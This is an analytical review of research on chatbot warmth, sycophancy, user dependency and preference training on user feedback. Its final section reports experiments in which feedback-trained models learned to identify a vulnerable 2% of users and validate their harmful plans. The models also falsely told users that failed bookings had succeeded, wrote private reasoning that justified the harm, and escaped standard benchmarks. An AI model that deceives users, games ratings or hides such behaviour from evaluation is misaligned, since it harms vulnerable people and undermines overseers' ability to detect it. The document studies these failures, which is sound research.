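In addiction research, a warning sign is that someone wants a thing more and more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this in individuals. They fitted one trend line to each person's daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was ("liking") and another to their weekly sadness at parting ("wanting"), then sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

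| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | Aligned engagement, 44.8% | Satiation, 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | Dependency, 23.4% | Aligned disengagement, 19.1% |

They expressed the effect of the trait on the dependency profile as a *number needed to harm*. This is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to suffer the outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

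In the current version of the paper, the number is 23 (a risk difference of 4.3 percentage points) for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones. It is 11 (a risk difference of 9.1 percentage points) for relationship-seeking chatbots in emotional conversations compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots in conversations about policy. An earlier version gave 20 and 12.

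The outcome isn't a tail harm, though figures like these sound alarming. Almost a quarter of all participants fitted the profile, including roughly a fifth of those with relationship-avoiding chatbots, and nobody had to be unwell or even inconvenienced to qualify. A person whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness at parting rose by a point would count. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user in 1,000, the number needed to harm for that outcome would be 1,000, whatever the number for this profile.

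The profile may also add little information beyond the averages. Liking fell over time with the relationship-seeking versions and rose with the others, while wanting rose with all of them. More people in the relationship-seeking groups would therefore fall into the "liking fell, wanting rose" cell even if no distinct group of dependent users existed. The sorting could also put the worst cases in the wrong cell. Someone who grows more enchanted with a chatbot and more distressed at leaving it, as Eugene Torres may have been for a time, counts as "aligned engagement" because liking and wanting both rise.

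The statistical evidence is also a little fragile. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value when the result goes that way. The earlier version gives one-sided p-values of 0.012 for relationship-seeking, 0.037 for emotional conversations and 0.004 for the combination. Doubling them raises the p-value for emotional conversations to 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but leaves the other two below it. If the five strengths had equal numbers of participants, the 95% interval around a difference of 4.3 points would run from just above zero to about 8.5. The number needed to harm could then be anywhere from 12 to several hundred.

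The result is better read as a sign that the trait worsens a common, mild pattern. A four-week trial can't show whether that pattern ever leads to serious harm.

### Separating flattery from friendliness

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the more relationship-seeking versions of the model were also more sycophantic. The model's sycophancy score on a benchmark rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so people who used those versions probably also got more agreement. Attachment peaked at +0.5 while sycophancy kept rising, which suggests that agreement alone didn't produce the attachment. But the trial's design can't separate the effects of relationship-seeking from those of sycophancy.

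Cheng and colleagues varied endorsement and tone separately. Their study, published in *Science* in March 2026, has 2,405 American participants and three experiments, one more than the preprint. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In one of these experiments, the reply was also either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial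 models do.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare sycophantic with non-sycophantic replies. The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, with a difference of half a point on a 7-point scale for willingness to repair. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

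Tone made no significant difference to either outcome. A neutral reply that sided with the user did about as much harm as a warm one, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to help. A modest interaction between tone and sycophancy might have gone undetected, but sycophancy itself had a clear effect. This is fairly good news for developers, because it suggests that a chatbot could stay friendly without causing this harm.

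Sycophancy raised both the quality ratings and people's willingness to return for similar advice (by 13%), while warmth had no significant effect on either. People were rewarding the agreement, which also made them less willing to apologise. Correcting the sycophancy would keep the friendly tone but remove some of what users liked, at least at the time.

A trial of breakup support hints that the loss need not be large. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot that tries to change how people think about the end of a relationship. After one session, its users rated it above the control system for empathy and support (6.3 against 4.8 on average) and were more likely to recommend it (7.9 against 5.8 out of 10). People can evidently like a chatbot that tries to change their beliefs instead of confirming them, though they might have liked a flattering one even more.

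Two features of Cheng and colleagues' design limit what can be concluded from it. First, they compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the benefit of criticism rather than the harm of flattery. Second, nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the conflicts discussed in the live chat. For someone like the Reddit parent with a violent partner, being less willing to repair the relationship would be a good outcome.

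The harm they measured also differs in kind from a delusion. It was mild, appeared after a single conversation, and was widespread, since adjusting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI hardly changed it. There is no small group for a gate to identify, so the case for a global mitigation is much stronger here than for tail harms.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but no closer to the right answer, much as if they had seen only evidence that confirmed their guess. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users went wrong in a similar way, but this experiment shows the effect in real people. This brings the evidence closer to delusion, though being too sure of a puzzle's rule is still far from believing in a false universe.

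### Ordinary chatbots over several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 American adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive, emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

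The first version, from March 2025, drew attention for reporting that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that this advantage faded with heavy use. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that they detected no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The revision is unsurprising because the original analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which the assigned version itself affected (4.4 minutes for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice). Once researchers adjust for something the treatment has changed, they are no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups.

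Heavy users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to the extra use. The correlations were also small. People whose daily use was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.03 points higher on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale and 0.10 points higher on a 1-to-5 dependence scale. Since every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

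Two trials compared chatbot users with people who had no chatbot, and both cast doubt on lasting benefits. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study led by the university, in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games.

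De Freitas and colleagues' finding that companion chatbots relieve loneliness may still hold for the hour after a conversation. But if the relief doesn't build up over weeks, a mitigation applied to everyone mainly puts pleasant moments at risk for most users. Those moments still have value, especially across hundreds of millions of users, but they are easier to weigh against a suicide than a lasting cure for loneliness would be.

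### Whether trials can identify who is vulnerable

Targeting a mitigation requires knowing who is at risk. The natural way to find out from a trial is to look for an interaction, meaning that the trait harms one kind of person more than another. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 such tests, comparing the effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot in emotional conversations across groups of people. No interaction was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

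Some groups responded more strongly to every version of the chatbot. People who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more sadness at parting than those who rarely or never used it, and 20 points more interest in future companionship. People with poorer social health found the conversations less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards. But these groups were not shown to be more susceptible to relationship-seeking in the strict sense, because a higher dose of it raised their scores by about as much as anyone else's.

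They could still be the right people to protect. If serious harm begins above some level of attachment, a group that starts 11 points higher is closer to that level, and the same increase will take more of its members past it. A gate could then help by finding people with high levels, even without evidence that they react differently to the dose.

Finding no interactions is also only weak evidence that none exist. The estimated difference in effect between two equal subgroups has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall effect as it needs to detect the overall effect itself, and correcting for 104 tests increases that number further.

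The other trials are no more conclusive. In the breakup trial, neither attachment anxiety (p = 0.165) nor distress at the start (p = 0.101) significantly changed how much people benefited. Men and younger people seemed to benefit more, but the researchers made those comparisons after the fact. In the trial with word games, people who wanted social connection attributed more human qualities to the companion, and people who attributed more human qualities to it reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, but this is a correlation within one arm of a small trial. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent, and they called for controlled research before anyone drew causal conclusions.

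Observational research links lower wellbeing to vulnerability more firmly than the trials do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with few social ties who turn to AI companions for emotional support have lower wellbeing. Isolated people who seek emotional support are likely to have lower wellbeing anyway, so this finding does not show that the companions are to blame, though the title suggests they may be. The trials were supposed to settle whether companions are the cause, but so far they have been too small and too short.

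### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a chatbot causes a serious delusion in one user in 1,000. We would expect about two cases among Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants, with a 13% chance of seeing none, so seeing none would not be very reassuring. When an event doesn't occur among n people, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which here is 0.15%, or one person in 680. At that rate, a product with 100 million users could harm almost 150,000 people.

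The calculation also assumes that four weeks is long enough for the harm to appear. Following 2,028 people for four weeks covers only 156 years of use, so if one user in 1,000 becomes delusional each year, the expected number of cases is 0.16.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot is harder still, because some people become delusional for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one version doubles the rate of delusions from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It would need about ten times as many to detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000. No published trial of a chatbot's personality comes close to either number.

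Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. Those in Kirk and colleagues' trial spent between 2 and 3.5 hours over the whole month. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The conversations that accompany delusions can last for hours or even days, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If harm rises steeply only at long durations, trials that stay within half an hour a day would miss it, however many people took part.

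An ethics board would probably not let researchers give a flattering chatbot to people with a history of psychosis to see how many relapse, and researchers who spot a participant in trouble have to step in. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored their participants throughout, but this also makes the worst outcomes less likely in a trial than at home. They screened volunteers for attention and engagement and state no psychiatric exclusion, but a person in crisis is unlikely to sign up for 21 weekday sessions or finish them.

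Dropping out can hide harm in the same way. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed the study. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled did, and the rules excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row. Most of the other 1,558 probably got bored or busy, but the results would look the same if a few had left because the conversations had begun to disturb them.

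A company could avoid several of these problems by giving a random half of its existing users less of a risky trait, instead of giving volunteers more of it. This would expose nobody to more risk than they already face, and it would include vulnerable people and people who talk all night. The 47,000 participants would be a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's users. The outcome would be hard to measure, though, because a company can see when a user stops writing but not whether that person has recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital.

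## Experiments that train models to be warmer

Without putting anyone at risk, researchers can train a model to be warmer, ask it thousands of questions and count the wrong answers. These experiments help establish whether warmth and inaccuracy share a cause inside the model. But they don't measure how much anyone would suffer, because a wrong answer to a quiz question doesn't harm anyone.

### Errors after warm training

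Ibrahim and colleagues tested five models, ranging in size from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning them to be warmer. The questions came from four standard sets: trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories, and medical exam questions that the researchers reworded to be about a relative of the user, such as a brother or wife. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, and error rates before the fine-tuning were between 4% and 35%.

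The researchers then added a sentence or two about the user. Warm training raised errors by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but by only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, warm training raised errors by 11 points.

Sycophancy accounts for only some of those 11 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so the user's false belief adds only about 3.4 points.

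The abstract gives a much higher figure, 10 to 30 points more errors. That range describes the worse combinations of model and message, as the earlier version's results for each model make clear. The table gives the rise in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
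| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B showed rises within the abstract's range for most kinds of message, while the two Llama models did so only when the user was sad. For GPT-4o, the one commercial model, the rise was about 8 points or less. A rise of about 7 points describes the typical effect better than the abstract's range does.

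Users' sadness widened the gap between the warm and original versions of three models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, so finding out how a particular chatbot treats unhappy users requires testing that chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues add that real messages may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question, in which case their tests overstate the risk.

### Controls for other kinds of damage

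Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but after adjusting for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher.

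Refusals complicate the medical results because the scoring excluded them on every question set except conspiracy theories. Llama-70B refused 633 medical prompts before warm training and 50 after, and Llama-8B went from 708 to 56. The warm versions so answered many questions that the originals had refused, which would have inflated their error rates if those questions were harder. The other three models refused few medical prompts before or after training, so refusals can't explain why their error rates rose.

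The most informative control is cold fine-tuning. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the warmth from the rewritten replies, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the result. Across the tests, the cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. The contrast with warm training is clearest for Qwen-32B when the user was sad and held a false belief. The original and cold versions both answered 77% of those questions correctly, while the warm version answered 49% correctly. This suggests that retraining on these conversations was not enough by itself to cause the drop.

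This control has gaps, though. The researchers didn't train a cold version of Mistral-Small, which had the largest losses on plain questions. They also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because cold training was unstable at higher rates, so each step changed its weights less. And a cold, direct style may help a model answer quiz questions, which could have hidden some damage from retraining.

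Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed models to be warmer, without retraining them. In the earlier version, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4 points on plain questions and barely changed when the user stated a false belief. Retraining can't explain Qwen-32B's losses, but Llama-70B's results show that a warmer tone doesn't always reduce accuracy.

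### Retraining without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues added the control that was missing, a model retrained with no change of tone. They started from the same public source, ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that users had chosen to share. From it they built a set of 15,870 conversations in three versions: one with the original replies, one with warm replies, and one with a tone matched to the task. They trained three models of about 8 billion weights on each version. The cells below give the change in score, in percentage points, after training with the original, warm and matched tones, in that order:

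| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −9 / −9 / −6 | −9 / −6 / −7 | −3 / −2 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 / −7 | −5 / −9 / −5 | −14 / −5 / −12 |
| Medical exam | −2 / −3 / +2 | −3 / −4 / −5 | −10 / −9 / −10 |
| Mathematics | −14 / +2 / −9 | +1 / −3 / +8 | −27 / −23 / −17 |
| Honesty | −16 / −8 / +20 | +32 / +34 / +37 | −26 / −11 / +4 |

The tests on misconceptions, trivia and medicine are the closest to those Ibrahim and colleagues used. Across these three tests and the three models, the average loss was 6.3 points with the original tone, 5.9 with the warm tone and 5.8 with the matched tone, so warmth did not add to the loss.

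Shi and colleagues blame the losses on a mismatch between the training data, which consist of long conversations, and the tests, which mostly ask single questions with short answers. DeepSeek's large loss in mathematics fits this explanation. Its developers built it to reason at length before answering, but ShareGPT replies mostly go straight to the answer, so training on them may have weakened that tendency.

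### Why the two controls disagree

Comparison with the cold control suggests that warmth causes the damage, while comparison with the original-tone control suggests that retraining does. Different amounts of training probably explain part of this disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats (15,870 once, compared with 1,617 twice), at double the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for open models. Both groups trained Llama-8B, which lost 0.3 points on plain questions after the lighter warm training and between 3 and 9 points on the three similar tests after the heavier training. Losses from heavy retraining could easily hide a small effect of tone.

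ShareGPT's original replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold replies in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. The replies therefore differ in more than tone, and imitating an older model's text may do more damage, whatever its tone. A fairer control would use neutral replies that GPT-4o had also rewritten, but neither research group included one.

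The tests also differ. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely on their four main question sets, while Shi and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions or checked answers for an exact match. Such details can change scores a lot. Before any retraining, Llama-8B scored 77% on a set of mathematics problems when Ibrahim and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, but 39% on the same set in Shi and colleagues' tests.

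The biggest gap is that Shi and colleagues didn't test their original-tone models on factual questions from users who were sad or stated a false belief. They did test sycophancy, by having a user give an opinion on politics, philosophy or AI research before the model chose one. But all three models sided with the user at least 93% of the time before retraining, so warm training had little room to make them more sycophantic.

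The two experiments together suggest that retraining itself caused some of the 7.43-point average rise, perhaps most of it in the smaller models. The retraining effect seen in the original-tone control explains much less of Qwen-32B's 27.5-point loss with sad, mistaken users, because cold training on the same conversations caused no such loss. The evidence that warm training can make a model unreliable is therefore strongest for the conversations that matter most for harm to a vulnerable few.

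### Matching tone to the task

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for sycophancy examples, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared, and even when every training reply was warm, no model lost more than 4 points on misconceptions, trivia, medical exam questions or mathematics.

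Honesty was an exception. The honesty test first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure, for example when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Uniform warmth lowered the score on all three models:

| Model | Before training | Warm tone | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
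| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The test has only 125 items, so Qwen's drop could be due to chance, but Llama's is too large for that. Matching the tone to the task recovered about two-thirds of Llama's loss and half of DeepSeek's, and raised Qwen's score well above where it started.

This time there was no original-tone control, so the training data may explain part of the fall. The comparison between warm and matched tones is better controlled, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies to the same prompts. The matched tone produced the higher honesty score on all three models, both here and with the ShareGPT data, although one of the six margins was only 3 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that uniform warmth itself reduces honesty, and it doesn't fit well with the paper's title. However, warm ShareGPT replies also produced more honest models than the original replies did.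 The matched tone may therefore score higher because firm, direct examples teach honesty, not because warm examples reduce it.

Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to the questions for Llama and DeepSeek. On trivia, accuracy fell by 5 points for the uniformly warm Llama and 4 points for the untrained Llama. On medical reasoning, the untrained Llama fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent users to crisis services instead of answering, while the warm version fell only from 53% to 49%. Warm training on suitable data evidently doesn't have to make a model much less accurate when users are upset. But these tests didn't combine an emotion with the user's own false belief about a fact, the combination that reduced Qwen-32B's accuracy most.

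A matched tone is also somewhat less empathetic than uniform warmth. A GPT-4o judge scored the models' replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5. With the ShareGPT data, Llama's score rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after warm training but fell to 3.36 with the matched tone. Qwen and DeepSeek also ended below their starting scores with the matched tone, although it was meant to be warm on such questions. The gap between uniform warmth and the matched tone was much smaller with the task-matched data, but uniform warmth still scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons across three models and six ways of scoring empathy. Users might not mind the loss much, since warmth had no significant effect on how people rated replies in Cheng and colleagues' trials.

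### Warmth by instruction

Instructions can change how warm a model is without retraining it. Shi and colleagues wrote four, ranging from a ban on emotional language to an order to put emotional connection above everything else. As the instructions called for more warmth, GPT-4o-mini's mathematics scores fell steadily from 91.5% to 86.1%, while its empathy scores rose from 3.7 to 4.7. Any reduction in warmth would therefore have improved accuracy but reduced empathy.

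Llama's score on common misconceptions, by contrast, stayed at about 74% up to the moderate instruction and fell to 68% only at the extreme one. Its empathy score had already risen from 3.5 to 4.0 at the moderate level, so a developer could have avoided this loss and kept a fairly warm model by switching from the extreme instruction to the moderate one. But Llama's medical reasoning score had already fallen by 4 points at the moderate level, so how warm a model can safely be made depends on what users ask about.

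An instruction to put accuracy first and be supportive where appropriate did even better than the ban on emotional language. It raised Llama's score on misconceptions from 74% to 80%, its honesty from 0.50 to 0.85 and its empathy from 3.5 to 3.8. Llama still sided with users' opinions 77% of the time, down from 96%. It was much less empathetic than under the extreme instruction, where it scored 4.7, but the result shows that a model can become warmer and more honest at once.

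### Agreeable characters

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) studied agreeableness, a trait close to warmth, in 13 open models. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave it 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. They measured each character's agreeableness by having the model fill in a personality questionnaire about that character.

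Nine of the 13 models agreed with users more often when they played more agreeable characters. The correlation was 0.87 for Llama-8B. The smallest model agreed with everything, whichever character it played. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, more agreeable characters agreed less often (a correlation of −0.48). Model size didn't predict the strength of the correlation.

The link holds partly by definition. The questionnaire measures a preference for avoiding conflict, so a model that plays an agreeable character well ought to agree with people. The prompts also asked for opinions, where agreement isn't necessarily an error. The results are therefore weak evidence about warmth, meaning a friendly tone.

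These results are more useful as a warning against reading too much into a correlation. Llama-8B agreed with 36% of the opinions when it played no character, but with only 5% on average when it played one. Almost every character was less sycophantic than the plain assistant. In all nine models where agreeableness and sycophancy were positively linked, playing a character reduced agreement on average. Making a character more agreeable increased sycophancy, but other parts of the instruction reduced it more.

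### Whether the trade-off is necessary

In these experiments, training models to be warmer reduced their accuracy by between 0 and 27.5 points, depending on the model, the training data and the user's message. Because warmer models sometimes lost no accuracy, the loss seems to come from how developers produce warmth rather than from warmth itself.

Results from newer commercial models support the same conclusion. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, measured how often reassurance takes the place of advice. They judged whether each reply would still contain a useful answer without its supportive sentences. In one example, a frightened user who has just lost a job asks what to do first. A reply that only offers comfort fails this user, who also needs to hear about claiming unemployment benefits.

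On questions designed to provoke this failure, GPT-4o failed 17.0% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 never did. When users wanted only comfort, GPT-5.4 gave unwanted advice in 2 of 35 replies, compared with 5 of 33 for GPT-4o. These samples are small, but they give no sign that OpenAI fixed the first failure by making the model indifferent to feelings.

The method of training seems to matter too. OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers publish copies from successive stages of training. On questions that combined distress with a practical obstacle, it failed 52.3% of the time both before and after fine-tuning on examples, but only 13.8% of the time after preference training. Preference training doesn't always help, because the outcome depends on what it rewards. In a single training run, Shi and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model mainly for empathy, without checking its answers against the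 facts. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points.

Replacing advice with comfort is also a different failure from sycophancy. In one of Ariel and Laban's tests, two people checked 80 replies for both faults. They judged 28 to be sycophantic and 6 to lack useful advice, and only 3 had both faults. GPT-5.4's perfect score is therefore encouraging about warmth and usefulness, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped flattering people.

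The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) presents Ibrahim and colleagues' result in its headline as a fact about friendly chatbots in general, but in their paper they say they don't claim that every method of adding warmth would have the same effect. They asked GPT-4o for reassurance and validation as well as friendliness, and they didn't select conversations in which a kind reply corrects a mistaken user, so their models may have learned that warm replies rarely disagree.

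They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Shi and colleagues' matched-tone data come close to the first idea, but the corrections are firm instead of warm. This difference matters most for unhappy users, who may be both the most likely to be misled and the most in need of kindness. Switching to a cold tone whenever a user seemed sad might prevent many errors, but it would remove warmth where people value it most.

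## Experiments that train models on user feedback

Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately trained their models to be warm. Preference training on users' own ratings could also teach a model to give harmful answers if a few users rate them highly. OpenAI used this kind of training in part for the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Experiments with simulated users can show which users would receive harmful answers after such training.

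### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, first demonstrated that training of this kind can single out a vulnerable minority. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. A second model wrote tens of thousands of opening situations. In some, the user tells a therapy chatbot about an urge to drink, gamble or steal. In others, the user asks a political question, wonders whether to try something risky, or wants a ticket that the chatbot cannot book because its booking tool fails out of the user's sight. The training then repeated the same loop:

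1. The model talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays each user and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignore the rest.
4. They train the model to make answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely.
5. The updated model talks to a new batch, until the ratings stop rising.

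At first, every simulated user was willing to reward a harmful answer. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged violence and drug use and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, thought of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's open Gemma-2 models, up to the largest, which has 27 billion weights.

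### When 2% of users reward harmful validation

Few people want a therapist to encourage them to steal, so Williams and colleagues next divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to responses that validated a harmful plan, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

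The gameable 2% of users get nearly all the harmful validation and the other 98% get almost none, so the harm is not an extreme form of a trait that everyone receives. Turning down the average level of agreement would therefore be a poor remedy. Since most users never received the harmful answers, a developer could remove them without taking away what those users value. The harm and the value share a training signal in this experiment, but the model has learned to produce them separately.

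The selection method may help explain why such a small group had so much influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations count as thumbs-up examples, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples. Real ratings could be skewed in a similar way if the most enthusiastic users are the ones who leave ratings.

### What the model can tell about its users

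A simple calculation shows why the profiles matter. Let p be the probability, given everything the model can see, that a user rewards harmful validation. Let g be the rating gained by validating such a user, and l the rating lost by validating anyone else. Validation raises the expected rating if

p·g > (1 − p)·l

If 2% of users are gameable and nothing distinguishes them from other users, training favours gaming only when the reward gained on a gameable user (g) is more than 49 times the reward lost on any other user (l). If a profile raises the probability that a user is gameable (p) to 0.9, g only has to exceed a ninth of l. Training will therefore tend to single out a rare group only if its members are easy to recognise.

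The cue doesn't have to describe vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation. It made more mistakes in this case, with 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users turning harmful.

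The closest later test is *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. The researchers varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The users' opening messages revealed little about which of them wanted this. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used, half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

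The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and did not change when there were none. The rise was only slightly smaller when at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points, compared with 13 for those who made no request).

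Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with each user's goal stated in words, and the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found reappeared. The model endorsed at least 96% of posters who sought validation, whatever they had done, but it endorsed at-fault posters who did not seek validation less often than the original model did. The same feedback can evidently lead a model to harm only a few users or to change how it treats everyone, depending on what it knows about them. When a harm affects one user in 1,000, targeting is the more likely danger, because users that rare would hardly shift the average rating if the model could not identify them.

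### Why benchmark scores missed the change

After the training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. This is partly due to averaging. If a model goes from never to always giving harmful answers to 2% of users, its overall rate of harmful answers rises by only 2 percentage points. Even that increase may not show up in the tests, because their questions don't include the profiles that trigger the behaviour.

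Benchmarks also failed to detect the change in Qwen, and averaging can't explain this because the change affected everyone. The trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original on a standard sycophancy test, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. That test mostly checks whether a model gives in to users on questions of fact, and a model can resist doing that while still excusing people's behaviour. A separate measure of validation didn't rise either, because it counted warm replies as validating even when they said the poster was at fault.

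Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. To find this kind of harm, a developer has to test the model on conversations like those it trained on and report the results separately for users who might reward harmful answers.

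### Mixing in safety data and filtering with judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the users' ratings unchanged. The first mixed examples from two publicly available safety datasets into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was under control. The safety examples probably taught the model how to treat ordinary requests without changing what it had learned about gameable users.

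The second remedy was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the main model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful answers;
- a longer set of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed;
- the general instruction again, with the rejected conversations used as examples of what not to do.

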